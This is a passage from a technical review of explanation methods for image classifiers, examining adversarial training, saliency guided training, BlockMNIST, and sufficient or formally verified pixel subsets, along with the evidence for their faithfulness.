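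They show why this should lead to concise maps when the classifier has a single layer. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the score is $w \cdot x$. The loss is $g(-y\, w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is convex and never decreases, as with the usual logistic loss. The adversary does the most damage by moving every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, $\delta_i = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$. This turns the loss into

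$$g\Big(\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| - y\, w \cdot x\Big)$$

One step of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 1, then changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_i = g'(\cdot)\,\big(y x_i - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\big)$$

Ordinary training would use only $y x_i$ inside the brackets. The extra term pulls every weight towards zero.

Let $a_i$ be the average of $y x_i$ over the data, a measure of how strongly pixel $i$ is associated with the label. If one measures brightness from the midpoint between the two class averages, $a_i$ is half the difference between those averages. For a pixel with a positive weight and a positive $a_i$, the average change satisfies

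$$\overline{\Delta w_i} \le \overline{g'}\,(a_i - \varepsilon)$$

where $\overline{g'}$ is the average slope of the loss. The two sides become equal as the weight approaches zero. A pixel whose association with the label is weaker than $\varepsilon$ therefore loses weight on average.

For example, a classifier might separate 8s ($y = 1$) from 3s. A pixel on the left of the digit might have an average brightness of 0.7 in 8s and 0.1 in 3s, so its strength is 0.3. Another pixel might have averages of 0.55 and 0.45, so its strength is 0.05. In ordinary training, both weights grow from zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a small weight on the first pixel still grows, in proportion to 0.2, while a small weight on the second shrinks, in proportion to 0.05.

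This effect carries over to integrated gradients maps. In a one-layer network, integrated gradients divides the change in output among the pixels in proportion to $(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i$, so a pixel with zero weight gets zero attribution.

The theorem is narrower than this example suggests. It describes the average effect of one training step, not the weights at the end of training. It also requires the pixel to be independent of all the others given the label, which is clearly false for neighbouring pixels in a pen stroke. The theorem also covers groups of pixels that are independent of the rest, but the whole image may be the only group for which that is a safe assumption. In that case, the result applies only to a weighted average over all pixels.

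Chalasani and colleagues also prove a result about stability for these one-layer networks. Adversarial training has exactly the same loss as ordinary training with a penalty on the largest sum of absolute attributions that integrated gradients can assign to the difference between an image and a nearby one. Stable maps are convenient, but they are not necessarily faithful. A method that returns the same map for every image is perfectly stable but explains nothing, and if a network reacts erratically to small changes in an image, a faithful map must be unstable too.

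### The comparison with L1 regularisation

L1 regularisation is a simpler way to get small weights. It adds $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$ to the ordinary loss, so the weight update becomes

$$\Delta w_i = g'(\cdot)\, y x_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$$

The update with an L1 penalty closely resembles the adversarial update, except that $g'$ does not multiply the penalty. As the classifier improves, $g'$ shrinks, so the L1 penalty becomes stronger relative to the data term. The adversarial penalty shrinks along with the data term, so its threshold stays at $\varepsilon$.

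The difference hardly matters in one-layer networks. On two tabular datasets, Chalasani and colleagues found that both kinds of training improved the Gini index by nearly the same amount. The gains were 0.06 for each on descriptions of mushrooms, and 0.17 and 0.15 on features of emails.

For images, they used deep networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, though their introduction mentions only the first two datasets. The table gives the average increase in the Gini index of integrated gradients maps and the loss of accuracy in percentage points, both relative to an ordinary network.

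| Dataset | Adversarial: Gini increase | Adversarial: accuracy loss | L1: Gini increase | L1: accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |

Adversarial training gave much sparser maps on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it also lost less accuracy than L1 regularisation. The two methods' accuracy losses don't match exactly on the other two datasets, but Chalasani and colleagues also varied the strength of both penalties and found that adversarial training gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. DeepSHAP maps gave similar results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

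They report increases because MNIST's black background makes even an ordinary network's maps sparse. An increase of 0.06 is still visible. If a map marks 157 inked pixels equally, dropping 47 of them raises the index by 0.06. On CIFAR-10, an increase of 0.081 corresponds to shrinking an evenly marked region by 8% of the image's area.

The adversary was much stronger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, $\varepsilon$ was 0.3, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 1, which lets the adversary turn black into dark grey. On CIFAR-10 it was 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, a single step of brightness, which probably explains why the CIFAR-10 network lost so little accuracy. The adversarial network on MNIST also trained for 100,000 steps and the others for 25,000, so longer training might account for some of the difference between them. All the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 70,000 steps.

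Chalasani and colleagues leave open why adversarial training works so much better than L1 regularisation in deep networks. A standard approximation suggests a reason. For a small $\varepsilon$,

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta,\, y) \approx \mathcal{L}(x, y) + \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like an L1 penalty on the gradient map. L1 regularisation, by contrast, penalises weights throughout the network, and in a deep network no single weight determines the attribution of one pixel. The sparser maps are also less surprising given this approximation, since training favours small gradients at most pixels.

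Bok and colleagues' work on CLIP suggests that the effect isn't limited to small images, although the maps of robust CLIP models looked more concentrated only after pooling. Neither experiment shows that the sparser maps are more faithful. Chalasani and colleagues didn't remove pixels or compare the maps with ground truth to test faithfulness.

### Saliency guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, go about it more directly. Their procedure teaches a network to give the same answer when the pixels it supposedly doesn't need contain noise. Each training step works as follows:

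1. Compute the gradient of the network's output for each image $X$.
2. Make a copy $\tilde X$ in which random values replace the half of the pixels with the lowest gradients.
3. Run the network on both versions.
4. Update the weights to classify $X$ correctly and to make the two outputs similar.

The loss for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(X),\, y\big) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big)$$

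The added term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the outputs are identical. If a two-class network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.5 on the noisy copy, the divergence is 0.37. Ismail and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ throughout.

The published procedure should rank gradients by absolute value. Its formula sorts them from smallest to largest, which would mask the pixels with the most negative gradients first. But a strongly negative gradient means that a pixel is influential, and Ismail and colleagues themselves treat only gradients near zero as a sign that a pixel is uninformative.

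The new training procedure reduces accuracy only slightly, from 99.4% to 99.3% for a small convolutional network on MNIST and from 92.0% to 91.5% for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it increases training time from about 47 minutes (118 passes through the data at 24 seconds each) to about two and a half hours (124 passes at 75 seconds each). It also doubles the memory needed for each batch.

For MNIST, Ismail and colleagues ran a removal test with a black fill. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, fell from 3,360 with ordinary training to 1,818 with saliency guided training. If both axes are in per cent, the average accuracy during removal fell from about 34% to 18%. Saliency guided training made accuracy fall faster with every attribution method they tried, even though it used only the plain gradient.

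They chose black because it is the natural background of MNIST, and they regard it as a known uninformative value. But the empty gaps in a 3 are informative too, and a map that correctly marks them scores badly because they are already black, so blackening them changes nothing. If the new training moved the large gradients from the gaps to the ink, the score would improve even if the old and new maps described their own networks equally well.

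The training objective also resembles the test. It rewards the network for ignoring pixels with low gradients, so the pixels with high gradients must contain most of the information the network needs. This may make the gradient's ranking more faithful for the new network. But early in training the gradients are a poor guide to which pixels are useful, and the procedure may teach the network to ignore pixels that happened to rank low at the start. The map would then describe the new network correctly because training made it so, but it wouldn't show which pixels an ordinarily trained network would have used.

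The CIFAR-10 evidence consists of example maps and plots of gradient values. The maps look more plausible, marking the object more and the background less. The plots show greater concision, with most gradients close to zero and a few far from it. Ismail and colleagues scaled the gradients in each example map to between −1 and 1, so one very large value can push all the others towards zero.

They didn't run a removal test on CIFAR-10 because no fill value for photographs is known to be uninformative. On MNIST, they found that filling with black, filling with the dataset mean, and filling with the mean and retraining produced different curves for the same ordinary network. The MNIST result is a good reason to be cautious about removal tests on photographs, but the faithfulness of the CIFAR-10 maps remains untested.

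Their best evidence comes from artificial time series, where they knew which values were informative, but the benefit seems to depend on the network. The gradient's precision, measured as an advantage over random rankings, rose from 0.106 to 0.168 for one convolutional network. For a Transformer, it fell from −0.054 to −0.062, so the gradient did worse than random with either kind of training.

### A digit and an uninformative patch

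Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built BlockMNIST, a version of MNIST in which they knew which part of each image determined its class. Each image has two 28-by-28 blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square patch of horizontal, vertical and slanted lines, unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

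They trained a ResNet18 and a fully connected network normally, and used adversarial training to make robust versions of both. All four networks reached 99.99% accuracy, which is possible only if they use the digit. Setting the uninformative block to zero left the predictions unchanged on almost every image.

The gradient maps of the ordinary networks marked both blocks, while those of the robust networks marked the digit and largely left out the uninformative block. Shah and colleagues confirmed the difference by counting how many of the highest-ranked pixels fell in the uninformative block. They found the same pattern with other pairs of digits and with all ten classes. Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, LRP and occlusion (which covers one patch of the image at a time) also marked the uninformative block in ordinary networks. In the robust networks, only LRP on the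 ResNet18 still marked it.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. They think an ordinary network's gradient marks places where evidence appears in *other* images as well as in the one being explained. To test this, they made BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the top block. The gradients of ordinary networks trained on these images marked the digit and left out the patch, as the hypothesis predicts. They also ruled out the random initial weights as the source of the marks, because the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

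This is much stronger evidence than example maps of frogs and ships, because the correct half of the image is known. The gradient's marks on the patch are wrong if the map is meant to show which pixels led to this prediction, but they may well be right if it is meant to show where a change would affect the score, since an ordinary network has to respond to a digit in either block.

The BlockMNIST-Top experiment supports this second reading. Networks trained on those images were only about 55% accurate, little better than guessing, when the digit was in the bottom block. They had learned to respond mainly to digits at the top, and their gradients were weak at the bottom. In both datasets, the gradient therefore marked the places where the network would respond to a digit. Shah and colleagues accept that this is intuitive in hindsight but consider it misleading, because most people would take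 a mark on the patch to mean that the patch mattered. They are right about how people read heatmaps, but the gradient in this experiment seems to be a reasonably accurate local explanation that people mistake for a global one.

### Why robust networks leave the patch out

Shah and colleagues also analyse a simpler dataset mathematically. In the easiest case, an image has ten values, and one of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class. The other nine values are zero, so the last five are zero in every image.

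An ordinary network can solve this by adding up the first five values:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

For $x = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, the score is 1 and the gradient is $(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, \dots)$. The gradient correctly leaves out the five positions that never contain evidence, but it doesn't distinguish the position that contains evidence in this image from the other four.

Their theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer and infinitely many units. It shows that one of the classifiers with the largest possible margin between the classes behaves like this sum, with gradients of equal size at every position that can contain evidence. The theorem does not show that training always produces this classifier, but in an experiment with 10,000 hidden units, ordinary training did produce equal gradients at the five positions.

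An adversary can exploit the sum because small changes at several positions add up. If every value can change by 0.35, the adversary lowers the 1 to 0.65 and the other four values to −0.35. The new sum is $0.65 - 4 \times 0.35 = -0.75$, which gives the wrong class.

A robust network has to ignore small values. One way is to apply a threshold at each position before adding:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \Big(\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i - 1)\Big)$$

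Values between −1/3 and 1/3 now have no effect. On the altered image, the third position contributes 0.95 and each of the others −0.05, so the score is 0.75 and the class is still correct. On the original image, only the third position is beyond its threshold, so the gradient is $(0, 0, 3, 0, 0, \dots)$. The thresholds that protect the network from small changes also make the gradient zero at the empty positions.

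Shah and colleagues conjecture that robust training leads to this second formula, up to scale, when the adversary can change each value by almost 0.5. They don't prove this, and the conjecture can't be right as stated for five positions. With changes of up to 0.49, the third position contributes 0.53 and the other four contribute −0.47 each, which gives the wrong class. A threshold near 0.5 would still work, and its gradient would also mark only the third position, so the explanation still holds. In their experiment, with changes of up to 0.35, the robust network's gradient highlighted the correct position.

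### The retraining comparison on CIFAR-10

Nobody knows the correct half of a CIFAR-10 image, so for ordinary photographs Shah and colleagues use a comparison they call DiffROAR. Like ROAR, it retrains a network on altered images. It keeps either the $k$% of pixels with the largest gradients or the $k$% with the smallest, sets the rest to zero, and trains a new network on each version:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy with the top } k\% - \text{accuracy with the bottom } k\%$$

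A positive value means that the pixels with large gradients are more useful for classification. A random ranking should give about zero.

For an ordinary ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the difference was negative whenever $k$ was below about 40%. A new network could therefore classify the images better from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. For robust versions of the ResNet50, the difference was positive, and it grew with the strength of the adversary used in training.

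The result for ordinary networks depends on the architecture. When Shah and colleagues kept 20% of the pixels, they got about −5 percentage points for a DenseNet121, 2 for an InceptionV3 and 1 for a VGG11. The robust versions all reached roughly 15. Shah and colleagues use the phrase "grossly violate" to describe how ordinary gradients can fail, which fits the ResNet50 better than the InceptionV3 and VGG11, whose gradients were only slightly better than a random ranking.

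DiffROAR shares ROAR's main problems. The retrained network may use different pixels from the original, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, and the arrangement of the kept pixels can reveal the class. This leakage could account for a considerable part of the advantage of robust networks, given how well Rong and colleagues' networks classified CIFAR-10 images from masks alone.

Shah and colleagues argue that the fill value can't affect their results, because they treat the images of every class in the same way. They got the same results when they replaced the zeros with random noise. But the positions of the removed pixels still differ from image to image and can depend on the class. Training another network on the masks alone would show how much of the difference comes from the masks' shape.

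Without retraining, the ResNets showed the same pattern, but both ordinary and robust fully connected networks had positive differences. BlockMNIST is therefore better evidence that robust networks have more faithful maps. The CIFAR-10 results agree with it but don't establish this on their own.

### Structure that doesn't affect the decision

Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) raise a more basic objection to reading gradients as explanations, in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Softmax turns class scores into probabilities using only the differences between them. One can therefore add any function $h(x)$ to every class score without changing a single probability:

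$$\frac{e^{S_c(x) + h(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x) + h(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

The gradient map of each score does change, by the gradient of $h$. Suppose a classifier of images with three pixels, $a$, $b$ and $c$, has the score $2a - c$ for "frog" and 0 for "truck". The gradient map for "frog" is $(2, 0, -1)$. Adding $5b$ to both scores changes it to $(2, 5, -1)$, so $b$ now looks like the most important pixel, although it has no effect on the probabilities. A suitable $h$ could give the map any structure, including a sharp outline of a frog.

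Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the gradients of real networks have recognisable structure because the class scores also act as an implicit model of the data. A high score for "frog" would then partly mean that the picture is typical of frog images, and the gradient would show how to make it more typical. They found that gradients became more structured when they trained this implicit model to match the data better, and less structured when they made the match worse. A map can therefore follow the shape of a frog because the network has learned what frogs look like, even if it distinguishes frogs from trucks by something much simpler.

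This seriously weakens sharpness as evidence, most directly for maps of a single class score. Adding $h$ doesn't change the gradient of a probability, the gradient of the classification loss, or the difference between two class scores. Chalasani and colleagues explained the probability of the true class, so an arbitrary $h$ can't have caused their sparser maps. Shah and colleagues mostly used class scores, but they repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with the gradient of the loss. The difference was still negative for the ordinary network, below about 30%, and positive for the robust ones.

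An implicit model may still help to explain why robust networks have such recognisable maps. Shah and colleagues think their BlockMNIST results support a related and widely held view, that adversarial training aligns a classifier's decision boundary with the structure of the data. If so, the outline of an object in a robust network's map could reflect both what the network uses and what it has learned about typical images. Researchers can't separate the two with a photograph alone, but with a dataset like BlockMNIST they can at least check whether the map stays within the informative region.

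### Which classifier the map explains

Readers can easily confuse the claim that the new classifier's map is faithful to that classifier with the claim that the map explains the old classifier, which people may already be using and want to understand.

BlockMNIST gives decent support to the first claim for robust networks, at least about which half of the image matters. The MNIST removal test also supports it for saliency guided training, subject to the reservations about the black fill. Neither result shows that the maps are right about finer details, such as which strokes distinguish one digit from another.

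The second claim has very little support. The two toy networks with five positions give the same answers on every unaltered image but respond very differently to small changes. The robust network's map marks one position, which suggests that the other four are safe to ignore. Anyone who used that map to understand the ordinary network would miss its main weakness, which is that small changes at those four positions make it fail. The ordinary network's less concise map shows that all five positions matter.

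Trained networks can also differ in which inputs they use. On the mushroom data, Chalasani and colleagues found that several features that strongly influenced the ordinary model had almost no influence on the adversarially trained one. The sparser explanation was right to omit those features because the adversarially trained model barely used them, but an explanation of the ordinary model would need to include them.

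Two networks with similar accuracy can also make different decisions. Ismail and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 92.0% and 91.5%, so they would disagree on 16.5% of the test set if they made their mistakes on different images. Before using the new network's maps to explain the old one, a researcher would have to check at least how often their predictions agree and whether removing the marked pixels also affects the old network.

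None of this matters if the new classifier replaces the old one. A hospital or a factory might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy for a network that depends on fewer pixels and whose maps are easier to check. Ismail and colleagues also used their procedure to fine-tune a network that had already been trained in the ordinary way. On CIFAR-10, this took 70 passes, compared with 124 when they used the procedure from the start. On MNIST, the fine-tuned network's removal score was 2,259, compared with 3,360 for the ordinary network and 1,818 for the one trained with the procedure from the start.

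## Small pixel subsets that are enough for the classifier

A network may need only a few pixels to reach its prediction, even if it wasn't trained to give sparse maps. A subset of pixels is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when those pixels keep their values and the others change. Dabkowski and Gal used this idea as a training goal for their mask generator. Other researchers search for a sufficient subset in each image, train a network to output one, or prove mathematically that a subset is sufficient.

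### Three kinds of sufficiency

Whether a subset is sufficient depends on how the other pixels change. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three cases:

- For baseline sufficiency, the other pixels take fixed values, such as black.
- For probabilistic sufficiency, they take random values, and the prediction must stay the same with at least a chosen probability.
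- For robust sufficiency, they can take any values within a given range, usually at most $\varepsilon$ from their original values, and the prediction must never change.

Take the three-pixel classifier with the score $2a - c$ again, with $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$, and suppose it predicts "frog" whenever the score is above 1.5. The table shows whether it still predicts "frog" when only some pixels keep their values:

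| Pixels kept | Others black | Others random, from 0 to 1 | Others change by up to 0.1 | Others change by up to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Yes | 50% of the time | Always | Not always |
| $a$ and $c$ | Yes | Always | Always | Always |
| None | No | 6% of the time | Always | Not always |

Keeping only $a$ is enough when the other pixels are filled with black, because $c$ was already black. It isn't enough when the other pixels can change by 0.6, because raising $c$ to 0.6 lowers the score to 1.4.

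The last row shows that a worst-case test over a narrow range can be much easier to pass than a test with a fixed fill. Keeping no pixels gives a score of 0 with a black fill, but if no pixel can change by more than 0.1, the score can't fall below 1.7, so the empty subset is robustly sufficient.

Finding the smallest sufficient subset is hard in all three cases. Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for common neural networks even with a fixed fill, so no fast general method is known. Practical methods therefore return subsets that may be larger than necessary.

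### Backward selection on CIFAR-10

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for subsets that are sufficient when the dataset mean replaces the other pixels. Their method, backward selection, works as follows:

1. Note which class the network predicts for the full image.
2. Replace one of the remaining pixels with the mean, record the probability of that class, and restore the pixel. Do this for every remaining pixel.
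3. Permanently replace the pixel whose removal left the probability highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no pixels remain.

The subset consists of the pixels removed last, with just enough of them for the network to reach a chosen probability, such as 0.99. The procedure takes about 525,000 runs of the network for a CIFAR-10 image. It may not find the smallest possible subset, because it chooses each removal without accounting for later ones.

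For three kinds of network, the average subset at a probability of 0.99 contained less than 5% of the image, or about 51 pixels. Carter and colleagues then kept exactly 5% of every image and compared these selected pixels with a random 5%. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set:

| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
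| Full | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Full | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The networks trained on full images were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the whole image, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average. This can happen because step 3 first removes pixels that count against the predicted class.

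People did far worse than the networks. Four participants classified 100 images that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. With 5% of the pixels, the participants were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people who see full images. Carter and colleagues suggest that colour helped the participants a little, since blue sky makes an aeroplane, ship or bird more likely. The group was small, and practice might have improved the results, but it would have to close a gap of more than 70 percentage points.

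An explanation can therefore be concise and faithful, in the sense that the network makes the same prediction from the marked pixels, but still look meaningless to a person. Its boundaries are also perfectly sharp, because the mask contains only zeros and ones. Carter and colleagues call the network's fault overinterpretation, which means that it finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. They argue that a faithful method should return such pixels if the network relies on them, and that methods designed to match human expectations may hide the problem.

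However, a sufficient subset doesn't show that the network relies on those pixels when given the whole image. A faster search method found different sufficient subsets on CIFAR-10, with many more pixels near the edges of the image. There are also a huge number of ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and backward selection can end up with any of them. Gupta and colleagues' masks could make a classifier confident of a wrong class, so running backward selection for the second most likely class too would be a useful test. If a picture of a frog also contained 51 pixels that were enough for "truck", the subset for "frog" would be weak evidence.

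### Whether the dataset is to blame

Carter and colleagues blame the dataset as well as the networks. New networks trained only on the selected pixels were about as accurate as those trained on full images, so the researchers conclude that these pixels contain real statistical patterns that hold across CIFAR-10. A network can therefore do well on the benchmark without learning what a frog looks like, but may fail on images from another source. The researchers recommend curating training data more carefully.

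The retraining result may also be explained by the choice of pixels revealing the first network's prediction, much as in the one-pixel code, because that network chose the pixels to support its prediction. Carter and colleagues used the predicted class instead of the true one to avoid adding information about the correct label. But the prediction is right for more than 92% of test images, so revealing it is nearly as useful as revealing the correct label.

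Their results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, such as those with added noise or blur, fit this explanation. The first ResNet20 classified 70.65% of these images correctly from the selected pixels, and the new networks trained on such pixels got 70.58%. For ResNet18, the figures were 75.15% and 75.25%. The new networks may have learned to recover the first network's answers, including many of its mistakes.

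The subsets also worked poorly on other networks trained on full images. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but on the same pixels another ResNet18 reached only 25.8% and a VGG16 27.5%. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns a network can learn. They may be right, but the pixels could also mostly reflect quirks of the network that chose them. Training a network on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would show how much information the pixel positions carry. None of this affects the finding that the original networks stay confident on the selected pixels, since that test involves no retraining.

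Misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images. Carter and colleagues see this as evidence that overinterpretation harms accuracy. Averaging the outputs of several networks increased both accuracy and subset size. Randomly dropping a fifth of the pixels also increased subset size, but it improved accuracy only on corrupted images, from 69.4% to 75.5% for ResNet20. On ordinary test images, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.0%. They treat larger subsets as a sign of less overinterpretation on the rather indirect grounds that people recognise images better when they see more pixels.

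### Networks that output their own subset

Backward selection is slow, and it tests networks on images they never saw in training. Sufficient subset training, which Bassan and colleagues propose, addresses both problems by training one network to give a prediction and a sufficient subset together. The network has an extra output between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the subset $S$ contains the pixels whose output is at least 0.5. Each training step runs the network on the full image, changes the pixels outside $S$, and runs it again. The loss is

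$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \xi\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{card}}$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions on the full image. The second penalises differences between the network's predictions for the full and altered images. The third adds up the extra outputs, which encourages small subsets. Bassan and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and tuned $\xi$.

They change the other pixels in three ways, one for each kind of sufficiency. Baseline masking sets them to zero, probabilistic masking gives them random values, and robust masking searches for the most harmful values within $\varepsilon = 0.12$ of the originals. The search takes ten small steps, each in a direction that increases the prediction loss.

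Bassan and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean the share of test images for which the subset stays sufficient under a particular kind of masking. For robust masking, this is the share for which the search finds no harmful change, though one may still exist.

These are the results for a small fully connected network on MNIST, with the faithfulness of each set of subsets under all three tests:

| Masking in training | Subset size | Change in accuracy (points) | Robust test | Random test | Black-fill test |
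|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 1.42% | +0.15 | 99.28% | 99.32% | 11.82% |
| Random | 0.65% | +0.36 | 98.85% | 99.11% | 8.16% |
| Black fill | 23.69% | −1.26 | 98.91% | 98.38% | 96.52% |

With robust masking, about 11 of the 784 pixels were enough for the network to classify almost every digit. But when the other pixels were black, the same subsets failed nearly nine times out of ten. With a black fill, the network needed about 186 pixels, roughly the number of ink pixels in a digit that covers a fifth of the image.

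The empty subset in the toy example suggests why. If the network is robust to changes of up to 0.12, no pixels need to stay fixed, and any 11 pixels will pass the robust test. The random test on MNIST also stayed within a limited range. On ordinarily trained networks, three older methods scored 97.5% to 98.1% on the robust test with subsets covering 2% to 40% of the image, which also suggests that the test is easy. Comparing the 11 pixels with 11 random ones, or with none, would show whether the choice of pixels matters.

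For CIFAR-10, Bassan and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with four kinds of masking and measured faithfulness for each:

| Masking | Average subset size | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, within 0.12 | 12.99% | 90.43% |
| Random, within 0.12 | 9.40% | 87.92% |
| Random, over the whole range | 50.75% | 15.95% |
| All zeros | 50.80% | 89.77% |

The two sizes near 50% on CIFAR-10 may have arisen because the extra outputs hardly moved from their random starting values, about half of which lie above the threshold of 0.5. Bassan and colleagues give this explanation for an MNIST experiment with a black fill, where the subsets settled at 50% of the pixels when $\xi$ was close to zero. If the same thing happened on CIFAR-10, these subsets are more or less arbitrary halves of the image, and the 89.77% shows only that the network learned to classify images with the other half missing. With unrestricted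 random values, the network didn't learn even that, since 15.95% is not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

The network selects pixels with a hard threshold, which could contribute to this problem because a hard threshold passes no gradient back in training. Unless the code replaces it with a smooth approximation, the faithfulness term can train the network to cope with the altered image but can't directly train it to choose which pixels to keep.

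Subset sizes on CIFAR-10 also changed unexpectedly with $\varepsilon$. The average subset covered 10.2% of the image for a range of 0.01 but only 0.91% for 0.05. For a given network, any subset that is robustly sufficient within 0.05 is also sufficient within 0.01, so the narrower range should require fewer pixels. Each range had its own network, so the results aren't contradictory, but the subsets for 0.01 were probably much larger than necessary.

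The search for harmful values may be too weak on CIFAR-10, and a stronger one might find many more failures. For an ordinarily trained ResNet18, subsets from backward selection contained 0.87% of the pixels, about nine per image, yet they passed the robust test for 84.64% of the images. In that test, the other pixels could each change by 0.12, or about 31 steps of brightness if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Nieradzik and colleagues found that a single step often changes the prediction of an ordinary network, although they used other datasets.

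The method's clearest advantage is its speed. It takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second to produce a CIFAR-10 subset, compared with 195 seconds for backward selection. Training with robust masking took 53 minutes instead of 8, and accuracy fell by 1.96 percentage points.

### Formally verified subsets

A verifier can replace the search with a proof. It is a program that tries to show mathematically that a network's prediction stays the same for every image within a given range. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, use one to build a subset pixel by pixel:

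1. Rank the pixels from least to most influential, by changing each one and recording the effect on the network's confidence.
2. Take the next pixel, and let it and all the pixels already set free vary by up to $\varepsilon$.
3. If the verifier proves that the prediction can't change, set the pixel free. Otherwise, add it to the subset.
4. Continue until every pixel is either free or in the subset.

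If the pixels in the subset keep their exact values, the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same when any or all of the other pixels change by up to $\varepsilon$ each. If the verifier always reaches an answer, the subset is also minimal, meaning that removing any one pixel would break this guarantee. A smaller subset with different pixels may still exist.

In the toy classifier, the subset depends on the order in which the procedure tries the pixels. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $a$ and $c$ can each vary alone without lowering the score to 1.5, but together they can lower it to 1.4. The subset is $\{a\}$ if the procedure tries $c$ before $a$, and $\{c\}$ if it tries $a$ first. Both subsets are minimal and proven sufficient, but $\{c\}$ omits $a$, the pixel with the strongest influence on the score. A proof of sufficiency therefore doesn't identify the pixels that matter most. The order also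 affects the subset's size on MNIST, where the average subset had 181 pixels with the usual ranking and 294 with a random one.

The MNIST experiments used $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so a black pixel could become only a very dark grey, yet the subsets still included many background pixels. Wu and colleagues explain this with a handwritten 2, where white pixels on the left or in the middle might make the digit a 0 or a 3. This is a plausible account of what the network learned, but changes of 0.05 can't draw a white stroke. It seems more likely that many faint changes add up to an adversarial perturbation. If no such perturbation exists within $\varepsilon$, the subset is empty, which happened for one handwritten 0 when they lowered $\varepsilon$ to 0.01.

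VeriX took 175 seconds per MNIST image on average. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) present its successor, VeriX+, which tests pixels in batches and splits a batch only if the proof fails. This helped cut the time on MNIST by up to 90%. They also propose using subset size to detect wrong predictions. A fragile prediction probably needs many fixed pixels, so errors should have larger verified subsets, whereas Carter and colleagues, who used a fixed fill, found smaller subsets for errors.

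Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, speed up the process with a cheaper kind of proof. They calculate an upper limit on how much each pixel could help another class overtake the predicted one, and free a whole batch if the limits add up to less than the available margin. These limits are cautious, so FAME may keep some pixels unnecessarily, and an optional run of VeriX+ can remove them. The table gives averages for MNIST images whose predictions were not already robust within 0.05:

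| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ | 280 pixels, 14 s | 160 pixels, 57 s |
| FAME | 225 pixels, 9 s | 122 pixels, 6 s |
| FAME followed by VeriX+ | 224 pixels, 14 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |

These subsets are many times larger than the 11 pixels from sufficient subset training, even though the other pixels are allowed to change less than half as much. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the networks differ and training with robust masking makes a network less sensitive to such changes.

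Verification becomes much slower for larger networks and wider ranges of pixel changes. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested a seven-layer convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU units on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.25. The standard procedure took about four hours per image and returned 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier timed out on all of them, so it never established that any of them had to be in the subset.

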